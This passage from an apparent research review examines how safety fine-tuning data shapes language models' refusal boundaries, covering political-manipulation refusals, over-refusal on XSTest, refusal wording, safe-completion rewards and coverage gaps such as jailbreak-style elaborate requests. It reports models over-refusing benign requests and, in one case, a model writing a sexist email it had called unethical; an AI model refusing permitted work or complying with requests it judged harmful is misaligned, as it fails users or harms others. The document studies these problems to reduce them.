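López-Ávila and colleagues tried two fixes. The first retried each failed request in up to four stages, with a stronger instruction in the later stages, and left only 79 requests (0.20%) without a refusal. The second attached a general-purpose refusal taken from a different request.

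Neither the retry method nor borrowed refusals was clearly better at producing refusals. After twelve passes over training data that also included general benign requests, Qwen3-8B refused 84.2% of the political test requests with the retry method and 79.5% with borrowed refusals. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 54.4% with the retry method and 79.2% with borrowed refusals. The researchers don't claim that any of their methods performs best.

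A model may also fail to refuse a request because the request is fairly innocent, in which case pairing it with a borrowed refusal adds a labelling error close to the boundary. The results don't settle this. In one comparison, the false refusal rate on XSTest was 15.2% when these requests were dropped and 25.2% when they were given borrowed refusals. With a different set of benign answers, the rates were 5.2% and 4.4%.

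### Does political refusal training make a model safer in general?

Before training, Qwen3-8B refused 9.47% of 6,000 test requests for political manipulation. After four passes over the refusals from the retry method, with no benign data, it refused 84.75%. Although the training data was entirely political, the same run nearly eliminated unsafe answers on three broader tests of harmfulness. It also left the model refusing 74% of XSTest's safe prompts.

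*C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports the same problem after training on refusals alone. The training brought Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmful requests close to its maximum, but the model largely lost its ability to distinguish benign requests from harmful ones.

To test how much of the safety gain was real, one can add benign data and see how much of the gain remains. The table gives results after twelve passes, averaged over two training runs with different random seeds.

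| Training data | Political manipulation refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe answers on broader tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 2.0% | 26.3% |
| Refusals only | 83.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| Refusals and general benign requests | 76.0% | 3.0% | 20.6% |
| Refusals, general benign requests and benign counterparts | 74.8% | 9.0% | 19.0% |

With about 5,000 general benign requests in the data, the model answers most of XSTest again, and its rate of unsafe answers rises to around 20%. Only six or seven points of the 26-point improvement remain, so most of the apparent transfer from politics to other harms was over-refusal. The refusals-only run used the retry method and the other two used a single attempt, but that difference is unlikely to explain a hundredfold change in unsafe answers.

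Training on a wide range of harmful requests works much better. Lee and colleagues trained the same model on such a range, along with benign requests, using a similar method. The average rate of unsafe answers on the same three tests fell from 26.0% to 5.6%, while false refusals on XSTest rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. The two papers may have used slightly different prompts and settings, but their figures for the model before training nearly agree.

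### Who writes the benign answers

López-Ávila and colleagues took their general benign requests from SafeChain, whose answers come from the much larger model DeepSeek-R1. They then had Qwen3-8B answer almost exactly the same requests and used WildGuard to remove any refusals. After four passes, this reduced false refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2% with single-attempt refusals, and from 25.2% to 4.4% with borrowed refusals. Unsafe answers on the broader tests rose modestly.

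Lee and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer a model's own answers. Suppose a guard model accepts a share α of them. Removing the rejected answers leaves the distribution closest to the original model, measured by KL divergence, among all those that always pass the guard. Its distance from the original is −log α, or about 0.05 if 95% pass. Another model's answers are further away unless they follow the same distribution as the filtered ones.

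This applies less directly here, because the benign loss doesn't train Qwen3-8B to copy an answer. The text only determines where training compares the model with its frozen copy. With DeepSeek-R1's text, many comparisons may happen at points that Qwen3-8B would seldom reach in its own writing, so the penalty may do little to preserve its usual answers.

The swap also changed both the writer and the check for refusals. Another comparison suggests that the writer mattered more. Qwen3-8B had answered the benign counterparts from the start, and when the researchers rebuilt them with the check added, they saw no significant further improvement. This evidence is only indirect, because those were different requests.

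### What the benign counterparts change

To test the boundary within politics, the researchers made 1,539 new pairs from an older set of requests with different subtopics. They compared models trained with and without the 5,000 or so benign counterparts, apparently with general benign requests in both mixes. False refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, and correct refusals fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. In counts:

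| 1,539 requests on each side | Without counterparts | With counterparts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, refused | 507 | 64 | −443 |
| Benign, answered | 1,032 | 1,475 | +443 |
| Harmful, refused | 1,414 | 1,350 | −64 |
| Harmful, not refused | 125 | 189 | +64 |

The model gained about seven correct answers for each additional harmful request it failed to refuse. That is a good exchange if the two errors are equally bad and equally common, but they are probably neither.

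Suppose that a share p of the requests near this boundary are harmful. The change is worthwhile as long as a missed harmful request is no more than

(0.2878 / 0.0416) × (1 − p) / p

times as bad as a false refusal, where the two decimals are the falls in the refusal rates.

| Share of nearby requests that are harmful | Break-even ratio of harms |
|---|---|
| 1% | 685 |
| 10% | 62 |
| 50% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 0.8 |

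A civics tutor for schools probably belongs near the top of the table, where the counterparts are clearly worth adding. A service that propagandists use heavily could be near the bottom. Even there, the lost refusals may matter less than they seem to, because neither model offers much protection against a propagandist who keeps trying. If each new request had an independent chance of getting through, the first success would take about eight attempts on average with the counterparts and about twelve without them.

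The counterparts seem to have made the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones, not just more likely to answer. Signal detection theory offers a rough check. Suppose that each request has a score for how manipulative it looks, that the model refuses when the score passes a threshold, and that the scores of harmful and benign requests follow two bell curves of equal width. Without the counterparts, the refusal rates imply that the centres of the curves were 1.84 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold alone until false refusals fell to 4% would have reduced correct refusals to about 54%. They stayed at 88%, which implies that the distance between the centres grew to 2.89 standard deviations.

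It is less clear which difference between the requests the model learned. In both example pairs in the paper, the benign request is a question and the harmful one is a command. The pair generator's instructions encourage this pattern by specifying factual or explanatory requests for the benign side and mostly persuasive writing for the harmful side. A model could therefore do well by answering questions and refusing commands to write something. A harder test would include harmless commands, such as one to write a neutral summary of both parties' tax plans, and harmful questions, such as which rumour would best keep a rival's supporters at home. *RefusalBench* uses stricter matching of this kind in biology. Its 141 prompts form 47 groups of three, and within each group only the level of biological risk varies while the framing of the task stays constant.

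The test pairs also came from the same generator as the training pairs, and the researchers had not completed a full check for near-duplicates between them. They used WildGuard both to check the training refusals and to grade the test replies, with no independent human grading. The grades recorded only whether a reply was a refusal, so some of the 189 harmful requests that the model didn't refuse may have received a balanced essay instead of propaganda.

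The drop in false refusals on the benign counterparts is too large to be a matter of chance. Most runs used a single random seed, but the researchers repeated three recipes with a second one. False refusals differed between seeds by at most 6.5 percentage points, compared with a reduction of 29 points in the main experiment. Refusals of harmful prompts differed between seeds by up to 3.1 points and fell by 4.2 in the main experiment, so the size of that drop is less certain.

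The second model gives further support. The researchers added the checked version of the counterparts to the same mix for both models and trained each for twelve passes:

| | Qwen3-8B, before and after | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign counterparts refused | 53.0% → 4.6% | 82.0% → 28.7% |
| Harmful paraphrases refused | 90.6% → 87.8% | 85.3% → 81.0% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 13.2% → 13.2% | 18.0% → 19.2% |
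| Unsafe answers on broader tests | 18.5% → 18.2% | 45.5% → 44.0% |

Both models improved by about 50 points on the legitimate political questions, but the second still refused more than a quarter of them. It is also a distilled Qwen model, so the result may not hold for less closely related models. The researchers have built a similar data set about religion but have not yet reported tests with it.

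### Matched topics and alarming words

The counterparts made almost no difference to XSTest results in either model. Training on a benign question about Pakistan's constitution evidently does little to prevent the refusal of a question about killing a Python process. To address that kind of error, López-Ávila and colleagues made a separate set, FakeHarm, of 11,955 benign requests that contain alarming words, such as "shoot" in a competitive game or "liquidate assets" in venture capital. WildGuard checked both the requests and Qwen3-8B's answers, and rejected 220 of the original 12,175.

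FakeHarm greatly reduced false refusals on XSTest, more than the general benign requests with DeepSeek-R1's answers did. It reduced them further even when the training data already contained the counterparts. The two kinds of benign data therefore correct different errors, and a developer who wants to fix both errors will probably need both kinds of data.

However, XSTest is a generous test of FakeHarm. XSTest's ten types of request are among FakeHarm's 18, and they account for three-quarters of FakeHarm's examples. The requests are new, but the result doesn't show that FakeHarm would help with alarming but innocent requests of other types. The test of the political pairs has the same weakness, since a single process generated both the training and the test requests.

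The paper is inconsistent about FakeHarm's effect on safety. The main text reports that adding it to refusal-only data reduced unsafe answers on the broader tests, but a figure caption describes a rise from near zero. The caption is more plausible because refusal-only training had already made unsafe answers so rare that the rate could hardly fall further. A rise would also fit the results of adding general benign requests, which restored the model's willingness to answer both harmless and harmful requests.

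### Who sets a political boundary

López-Ávila and colleagues call the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information "a normative deployment choice", and argue that policies drawing this line should be transparent and accountable. One request they label harmful asks for a compelling argument that the Pakistani army must be permanently disbanded and kept out of politics. A newspaper columnist could make that argument, and in many countries the law would protect it. The 1,414 refusals counted as correct are therefore correct only under a policy that excludes such writing.

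Other evaluators count similar refusals as errors. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones, although the researchers sent every request from Australia. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) also treats refusal as a fault in its test of political even-handedness, where refusal rates ranged from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 10% for Grok 4.3.

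The disagreement is partly about where a company deploys the model. A tax office has good reason not to let its assistant write polemics, and a citizen who wants one can easily get one elsewhere. That reasoning is much weaker for a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users, or for a base model that other companies build on without knowing what it refuses.

Governments can also set the refusal boundary. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety training methods can serve censorship just as well as protection. They cite a report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Matched pairs could make this censorship harder to notice. Users soon notice when a model refuses all political questions, but if it answers factual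 ones and refuses only criticism, they may think it is just being careful.

The methods can also make a model refuse fewer political questions. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), a team that included two of the same researchers, Iker García-Ferrero and Román Orús, changed the internal activations of a Chinese Qwen model so that it answered political questions it had refused. One question was what young Chinese people think of their political system, and the altered model gave a balanced answer.

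Even a developer with a neutral policy could set the refusal boundary unevenly. In the political data, 28 of the 38 personas have radical views, with more on the radical left than on the radical right. López-Ávila and colleagues' model might refuse one side's arguments more readily than the other's, but they don't report refusal rates by persona. A simple way to check would be to swap the party or leader named in otherwise identical requests.

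Users can't learn the policy by asking the model. In the Oversight Board's tests, some models refused to write a critical flyer about Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general rule against criticising named world leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board wants companies to publish how they handle government demands that conflict with human rights standards, and to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal.

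## How the answers attached to the examples move the boundary

The wording of the refusals in the training data affects where a model's refusal boundary falls, so two developers who train on the same prompts and agree on which requests to refuse can still end up with different boundaries. The most direct evidence is in *Refuse without Refusal*, which keeps the requests fixed and changes only the answers to the harmful ones.

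### Statement, rationale or both

A typical refusal contains a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. The researchers took harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' data and used a large Llama model to rewrite the refusals in three versions: the statement alone, the rationale alone, and the statement followed by the rationale. For a request about making counterfeit money, the rationale-only answer explains that counterfeiting is illegal and can bring severe penalties, without giving any help or explicitly refusing.

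They mixed these examples with 1,024 ordinary ones from Alpaca and fine-tuned four base models. The table shows how many of XSTest's safe prompts Llama-3.1-8B then answered.

| Safety examples | Statement only | Rationale only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 70% | 35% |

With 1,024 safety examples, all three versions complied with at most 3% of the prompts in each of two sets of harmful test prompts, so a developer who tested only for harmful answers would see almost no difference between them.

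More safety data made the statement-only model far more prone to false refusals but hardly changed the rationale-only one. If the number of ordinary examples stayed at 1,024, the harmful share of the data rose from 20% to 67% across the table. A safety mix tuned with one style of refusal may therefore be wrong for another. But the amount of safety data can still matter with rationales. Qwen2.5-7B answered 65% of the safe prompts after training on 256 rationales and 54% after 2,048, which was still more than with statements.

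Using rationales alone sometimes reduces safety slightly. With 512 examples, the rationale-only version of Mistral 7B complied with 12% of one set of malicious instructions, compared with 2% and 3% for the other versions. But on four harder tests, which include adversarial prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's average compliance was 20% with rationales alone and 21% with both parts.

Two smaller changes to the answers also moved the boundary. With 256 examples, moving the statement from the beginning of the answer to the end raised Llama's score on the safe prompts from 39% to 60%. Rationales that named the requested action led to a score of 80%, compared with 66% for generic ones about "this kind of behavior".

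### Why a stock phrase spreads

A model can learn to predict "I'm sorry" during fine-tuning just by detecting that a request resembles the safety examples, and an alarming word may be enough if it never appears in the ordinary examples. The model has to represent what the user asked for if the answer instead begins with a specific reason, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal". Placing the reason after an apology doesn't have the same effect, because the model starts to refuse before it has to predict the reason.

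The explanation in *Refuse without Refusal* is similar: fixed statements strengthen the link between surface words and refusal. The researchers first looked at the entropy of the first token,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the possible tokens. On harmful prompts, the entropy was 0.04 for Llama trained with both parts and 1.11 with rationales alone. That is roughly the difference between one possible opening and three equally likely ones. On safe XSTest prompts, the figures were 0.25 and 0.84. They then removed words from the prompts to see which ones affected the entropy. In the model trained with both parts, a risky word had the main influence in 48 of 79 XSTest prompts, and a word that carried the meaning did in only seven. With rationales alone, meaningful words dominated in 78.

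Low entropy could reflect the repetitive training answers, so the experiments that changed those answers are more informative. Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale cut the share of safe prompts that Llama answered from 71% to 44%, even though nothing in the phrase suggests refusal. A fixed opening that marks the safety examples seems to trigger refusals regardless of its wording. Replacing the stock apology with 15 differently worded ones raised the share from 39% to 55%, still well below the result with no apology.

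In another experiment, the researchers added the statement only to answers whose requests contained "kill", about a fifth of the 256, and used rationales for the rest. They repeated this with "drug", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and tested each model on 50 harmless requests per word. Each test is small, and Llama's score on the "money" requests dropped whichever word was paired with the statement. But across four models and five words, the model trained to apologise at a given word had the lowest score on that word in 18 of 20 cases and tied for the lowest in the other two, which would rarely happen by chance. This kind of shortcut is a problem for technical users because words that Xue and colleagues list as triggers, such as "inject" and "drop", are routine in database work.

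### How much of the gap is real

The judge in these tests counted a reply to a safe prompt as a refusal if it contained any refusal wording or disclaimer, even when an answer followed. One reply to a question about shooting a goal in football contained an apology for having no physical abilities, followed by tips on technique. Under this rule, it counts as a refusal.

This rule favours rationale-only training, which teaches no apologies. It probably exaggerates the gap between rationale-only models and models trained on both parts, but it is less likely to explain the statement-only results, because those training answers stop after the apology. The rationale-only Llama model answered 71% of the safe prompts according to the strict judge, 74% according to human raters, and 81% according to a more lenient judge. The paper doesn't report this comparison for the models trained with statements,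 so it is unclear how much the rule exaggerates the gap.

Length doesn't explain the gap. Cutting each rationale to its first sentence made the answers about as short as the bare statements, and Llama still answered 74% of the safe prompts.

Labelling errors may explain some of this effect. One "harmful" training request asks what happens if a fork is left in a microwave for five minutes. The rationale, that the metal can spark and start a fire, is a good answer on its own, but the apology in front of it makes the target a false refusal. Removing the refusal statements therefore corrected some bad labels as well as changing the style, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

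### Putting reasoning before the refusal

If an early apology commits the model to refusing too soon, some reasoning before the apology should help. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Think Before Refusal* on 15 base models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Their training data had 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 harmful requests. One version answered the harmful requests with only a refusal, and another added a short reflection on the request before the refusal.

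Llama-2-70B answered 64% of XSTest's safe prompts after training without reflections and 96% after training with reflections written by GPT-4. Reflections that the base models wrote themselves helped less. The loss of safety was small and inconsistent. Gemma-2-9B's compliance with malicious instructions rose from 7% to 10% with its own reflections but fell to 3% with GPT-4's.

All 200 harmful examples ended in refusal, so none showed a reflection leading to a helpful answer, but the models still learned to reflect and then help. When asked how to kill a Python process, Llama-2-7B first said the question was about a programming operation and then answered it. This fits the result for rationales that name the requested action, since both kinds of training answer make the model state what was requested. When only half of the safety examples had reflections, the same model advised against killing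 the process and suggested restarting the computer.

Asking for reasoning in the prompt is less dependable. Si and colleagues found that it raised an existing Gemma 7B chat model's score on the safe prompts from 52% to 68%. But in *Refuse without Refusal*, adding "Let's think step by step" made little difference to models trained on apologies.

Reasoning can also make a model less safe. In the FalseReject experiments, Llama-3-8B complied with most harmful prompts after training on general data with written-out reasoning. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim et al., 2026) suggests that this happens because reasoning models learn mainly from maths and coding examples, which restate a problem and then solve it. The seven reasoning models tested in the paper were nearly perfect at recognising harmful requests when asked to classify them, but they complied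 with such requests far more often than ordinary chat models did. One model, told to consider harm first, called a request for a sexist email unethical, then wrote the email because the user had asked for it.

Their remedy adds a step between restating the problem and solving it, in which the model writes whether the request is harmful and why. If it is harmful, the reasoning stops there. They trained the models on about 900 harmful and 100 benign requests, and found that the models reasoned noticeably worse without the restatement.

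The content of the reasoning examples matters as much as their presence. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares two earlier methods that train on reasoning. R2D, which has the model evaluate its own reasoning steps, produced many correct refusals but also many more false ones. SafeChain reduced false refusals but gave limited protection against harmful requests.

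Refusals may not need reasoning. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the refusals and left it in the benign answers. For Qwen3-0.6B, the average error rate on the safety tests fell from 29.6% to 27.0%, but the model's score on reasoning tasks also fell, from 44% to 42%. The effects differed between models.

### Rewarding the answer instead of sorting the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training drops the assumption, made so far in this report, that a request belongs on one side of the boundary. It does this for dual-use requests, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. OpenAI's paper gives two prompts that ask for the same figures for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, and the other starts "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, fully answered the first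 and refused the second. It had learned to judge the apparent intent, even though the danger came from the figures that both prompts asked for.

Safe-completion starts with supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then favours high-scoring replies, as preference training does, but with scores from two reward models. One scores how well the reply keeps to the safety policy, s, and the other scores its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

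r = h × s.

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safe alternative. The scores below are invented, for a request like the one about the pyrogen.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

A reply with a severe violation gets no reward, however helpful it is. But a complete answer with a mild violation and a safety score of 0.7 would get 0.70, more than any reply in the table. The outcome therefore depends on how steeply the safety score falls as the answer gets more detailed.

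OpenAI compared the two kinds of training in a pair of models that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. An AI grader rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, and only safe replies counted toward the helpfulness score.

| Change with safe-completion | Benign | Dual-use | Malicious |
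|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, safety | similar | higher | similar |
| Controlled pair, helpfulness | slightly higher | slightly higher | up by more than 1 point |
| o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, safety | higher | up 9 percentage points | up 10 percentage points |
| o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, helpfulness | higher | higher | higher |

Human reviewers compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair of models, they rated 90% of replies safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful in 30%.

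The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, however, safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. OpenAI suggests these extra failures were probably of low severity, which a multiplied reward would penalise only lightly.

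The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts comes partly from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3. A model can gain two points without giving any of the requested information. For example, GPT-5 declined to give any figures in reply to the engineering version of the pyrogen prompt, and suggested safety standards and the manufacturer's data instead. A professional who needed the figures would call that a refusal, and the strict judge in *Refuse without Refusal* would classify it as one. Here safe-completion replaced a full answer with a partial one, so it doesn't necessarily reduce false refusals on dual-use requests.

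### When neither label is right

The difficulty for contrast data is that both labels may be wrong for a dual-use request. Let d be the amount of detail in a reply, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full answer. If a share p of the people who send the request mean harm, the expected value of the reply is

V(d) = (1 − p) b(d) − p c(d),

where b is the benefit to an innocent user and c is the harm a malicious one could do. Suppose that p is 5%, that an overview has a benefit of 0.6 and a harm of 1, and that a full answer has a benefit of 1 and a harm of 30. The full answer is then worth −0.55, a refusal 0 and the overview 0.52. Training on "answer" or "refuse" teaches the model to pass over the best reply. Labelling the two pyrogen prompts as a contrast pair would be worse still, since it would teach the model that the phrasing decides who gets the figures.

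A clear line is still right when harm rises in proportion to benefit. In that case c(d) = C × b(d), and the same formula becomes V(d) = b(d)[(1 − p) − pC]. The bracket doesn't depend on d, so the best reply is either a full answer or a refusal. A request for a working method to make a pathogen more dangerous is probably close to this case.

Partial answers are also hard to get right. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task. An AI grader judged 58% of the high-level answers to dual-use prompts unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. Keeping answers high-level didn't make them reliably safe, but the comparison doesn't show that it made them more dangerous, because models may have chosen high-level answers for the riskier prompts. When models turned the request into a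 safer task and answered that concretely, the grader judged only 19% of the answers unsafe.

Uppaal and colleagues also reworded each dual-use prompt four times. In 25% of the sets, a model's replies were safe for some wordings and unsafe for others, so grading outputs had not removed the sensitivity to phrasing that OpenAI criticised in refusal training. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, often answered a prompt unsafely but, when asked about it separately, classified it as needing a limited answer. The grader was least reliable on these prompts. Its harm scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 between one human rater and the others.

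OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal when a user clearly states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. The model has to learn this boundary from requests that state such an intent and requests that don't. OpenAI's safety reward model has to learn a different boundary, between a general overview and usable instructions. The natural training examples for that are pairs of answers to the same request.

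## What happens when a kind of request is missing from the data

Training data may have no examples of a kind of request, or it may have examples on only one side of the refusal boundary. These two coverage gaps tend to cause opposite errors. Developers can create either gap by accident, for instance by discarding requests for which a generator wrote no usable answer.

Suppose the invented model's 100 harmful and 900 ordinary examples are all short and direct. Some users instead send elaborate requests, which wrap a question in a long scenario or give the model a role to play. The table shows the net push towards refusal for two such requests, one harmless and one harmful, as the developer adds elaborate examples. The harmless request has invented similarities of 0.05 to the plain harmful examples, 0.05 to the ordinary ones, 0.60 to elaborate harmful ones and 0.70 to elaborate benign ones.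 The harmful request's similarities, in the same order, are 0.20, 0.05, 0.80 and 0.50.

| Elaborate request | No elaborate examples | 100 harmful ones added | 100 benign ones added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −40 | +20 | −50 |
| Harmful | −25 | +55 | +5 |

The model answers both requests if the data has no elaborate examples, because neither request closely resembles anything in it and the ordinary examples are more numerous. It refuses both if the only elaborate examples are harmful. It treats both correctly only if the data has elaborate examples that are harmful and elaborate examples that are benign.

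### Plain and elaborate requests

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) reports an experiment with almost exactly this design. It introduced WildJailbreak, the data set that Li and colleagues later used. GPT-4 wrote about 50,000 plain harmful requests in 13 risk categories, and about as many plain benign ones that look harmful in the ways XSTest describes. Language models then rewrote both kinds into elaborate versions, about 83,000 harmful and 79,000 benign. In one elaborate benign request, a whole paragraph of imaginary constraints comes before the question, which is why left-handed people might face discrimination in some fields.

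The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples plus different combinations of the four kinds, with 50,000 of each kind in the full mix. They had removed the refusals from the ordinary data because some of those answers began by refusing and then complied. They tested the models on elaborate requests (250 benign and 2,000 harmful), XSTest's safe prompts, and HarmBench, a set of plain harmful requests.

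| Safety examples added | Elaborate benign refused | Elaborate harmful answered | Safe XSTest prompts refused | HarmBench answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 59.1% |
| Plain harmful | 2.0% | 58.2% | 10.4% | 5.0% |
| Plain harmful and benign | 1.2% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Elaborate harmful | 54.8% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 32.1% |
| Elaborate harmful and benign | 2.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 20.8% |
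| Both harmful kinds | 54.4% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 5.7% |
| All four kinds | 1.6% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 3.1% |

Refusals of elaborate benign requests exceed 50% in the two rows where the training data had elaborate harmful examples but no elaborate benign ones, and stay below 3% in all the others. The 300,000 ordinary examples in every mix did not prevent these refusals. Plain benign look-alikes might have helped, but no row includes them with elaborate harmful examples and without elaborate benign ones.

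False refusals also rose mainly for the form of request used in the harmful examples. Plain harmful examples barely raised refusals of elaborate benign requests, and elaborate harmful examples did not raise refusals of XSTest's plain prompts. Safety transferred between forms a little better. Elaborate harmful examples cut harmful answers on HarmBench from 59% to 32%, but with plain harmful examples the model still answered 58% of the elaborate harmful requests.

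The evidence that benign counterparts matter is much weaker for plain prompts. The model refused 21 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts with no safety data, 26 after training on plain harmful examples alone, and 16 when the data also had plain benign ones. With all four kinds in the data, it refused 22. Chance could produce the ten-prompt gap between 26 and 16.

The ordinary examples probably explain why the two forms differ so much. Most everyday requests are plain, so a model sees thousands of plain requests with helpful answers whatever the safety data contains. If the only elaborate requests in its data are harmful, the elaborate form predicts refusal perfectly, and the model can fit the data without using anything else in the request. An experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* produced a similar shortcut by attaching apologies only to requests containing a chosen word.

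So false refusals seem to appear mainly where harmful examples have a recognisable form that no benign example shares. Adding both kinds of benign examples to both kinds of harmful ones reduced refusals of elaborate benign requests from 136 to 4 out of 250 (1.6%), while harmful answers to elaborate requests rose only from 4 to 34 out of 2,000. However, the elaborate test requests came from the same process as the training data, so the 1.6% refusal rate may not hold for people who write long requests in their own way.

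Data can also include a kind of request without teaching the right response to it. When the researchers trained a Llama 2 model on older public safety data, it gave harmful answers to 66% of HarmBench requests, more than a model trained without safety data. They suspected that this data, made for preference training, pairs a bad answer with one that is only somewhat better. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found this problem in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference data set in which 82% of the preferred answers were unsafe.

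### Categories of harm

Most developers plan coverage with a list of harm categories. Kumar and colleagues studied how a category's share of the data relates to safety. They filtered two public data sets down to 10,931 pairs, each with a safe answer and an unsafe one, then used the pairs for preference training on three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters whose refusals other developers had removed. GPT-4o-mini sorted the training prompts, and the prompts of three public tests of harmfulness, into categories. The table lists some of these categories.

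| Category | Share of training prompts | Harmful answers in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% |

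Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts had a combined harmful-answer rate of 29.7%, compared with 16.5% for the larger categories. The larger categories include a catch-all group of prompts that were not clearly harmful, which had a rate of 51.8%. Without that group, the rate for the larger categories is about 14%.

Failure rates depend on more than a category's share of the data. Child sexual abuse had the smallest share and no failures, while illegal activity had one of the largest shares and failed more often than hate or physical harm. "Illegal activity" may be too broad a category, since examples about burglary may not help much with requests about smuggling. Kumar and colleagues also compared existing categories instead of removing any from the data, and the rare categories may have had harder test prompts.

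Presenting the same pairs in three stages, from easy to hard, reduced harmful answers from 29.7% to 7.5% in the rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the others. Both rates fell by about three-quarters, so the rate in the rare categories remained higher.

These models refused only 0% to 1.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, although the data had no set of look-alikes with helpful answers. One-sided data therefore doesn't always cause false refusals. XSTest's prompts are plain, and leaving out a kind of request did little harm on plain prompts in the WildJailbreak experiment either. The starting models had also lost most of their tendency to refuse, and the preferred answers in such data don't have to be refusals.

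A list of harms can leave out a subject, and nobody will notice if the tests use the same list. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that models from several developers protect demographic groups unevenly. It suggests that safety data concentrates on the most publicly visible kinds of abuse and has too few examples of language that targets disabled people, though this could not be checked from the models' behaviour alone. The gaps can also differ by language. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) found no natively written coverage of self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili.

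*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared five public safety data sets without relying on the categories their makers had assigned. It converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and an algorithm sorted the prompts into six clusters. The data set from the company Gretel was concentrated on privacy, and WildGuardMix on self-harm. These results are approximate because the clusters overlapped somewhat and GPT-4 named each one from a handful of prompts.

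The median prompt had between 55 and 136 characters in three of the data sets and more than 700 in the other two. If a developer took harmful examples from a set with long prompts and benign ones from a set with short prompts, length would separate the two groups almost perfectly. This would recreate the one-sided gap in the WildJailbreak experiment.

Prompt length can also vary with the category of harm. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) found that prompts in safety data for image generators cluster around 12 and 45 words, and that each category clusters around only one of these lengths. Counting examples by category would not reveal this. A data set with 50,000 elaborate harmful requests and no elaborate benign ones would also pass an audit based only on those counts, as long as the harmful requests covered every category.

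### Writing rules for both sides

Training data for guard models has similar gaps, and some are in the answers rather than the requests. Developers who train a guard model to judge answers often collect harmless answers from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and harmful answers from models without safety training. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that two training sets built this way contain refusal phrases almost only in answers labelled harmless. A guard model can then learn to treat the phrase itself as a sign of safety, a shortcut also found in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. The data for *Aegis2.0* (2025) had too few refusals because older models had complied with many of the harmful requests, so its developers added 5,200 synthetic answers that refuse, explain the danger or steer the user towards something safer.

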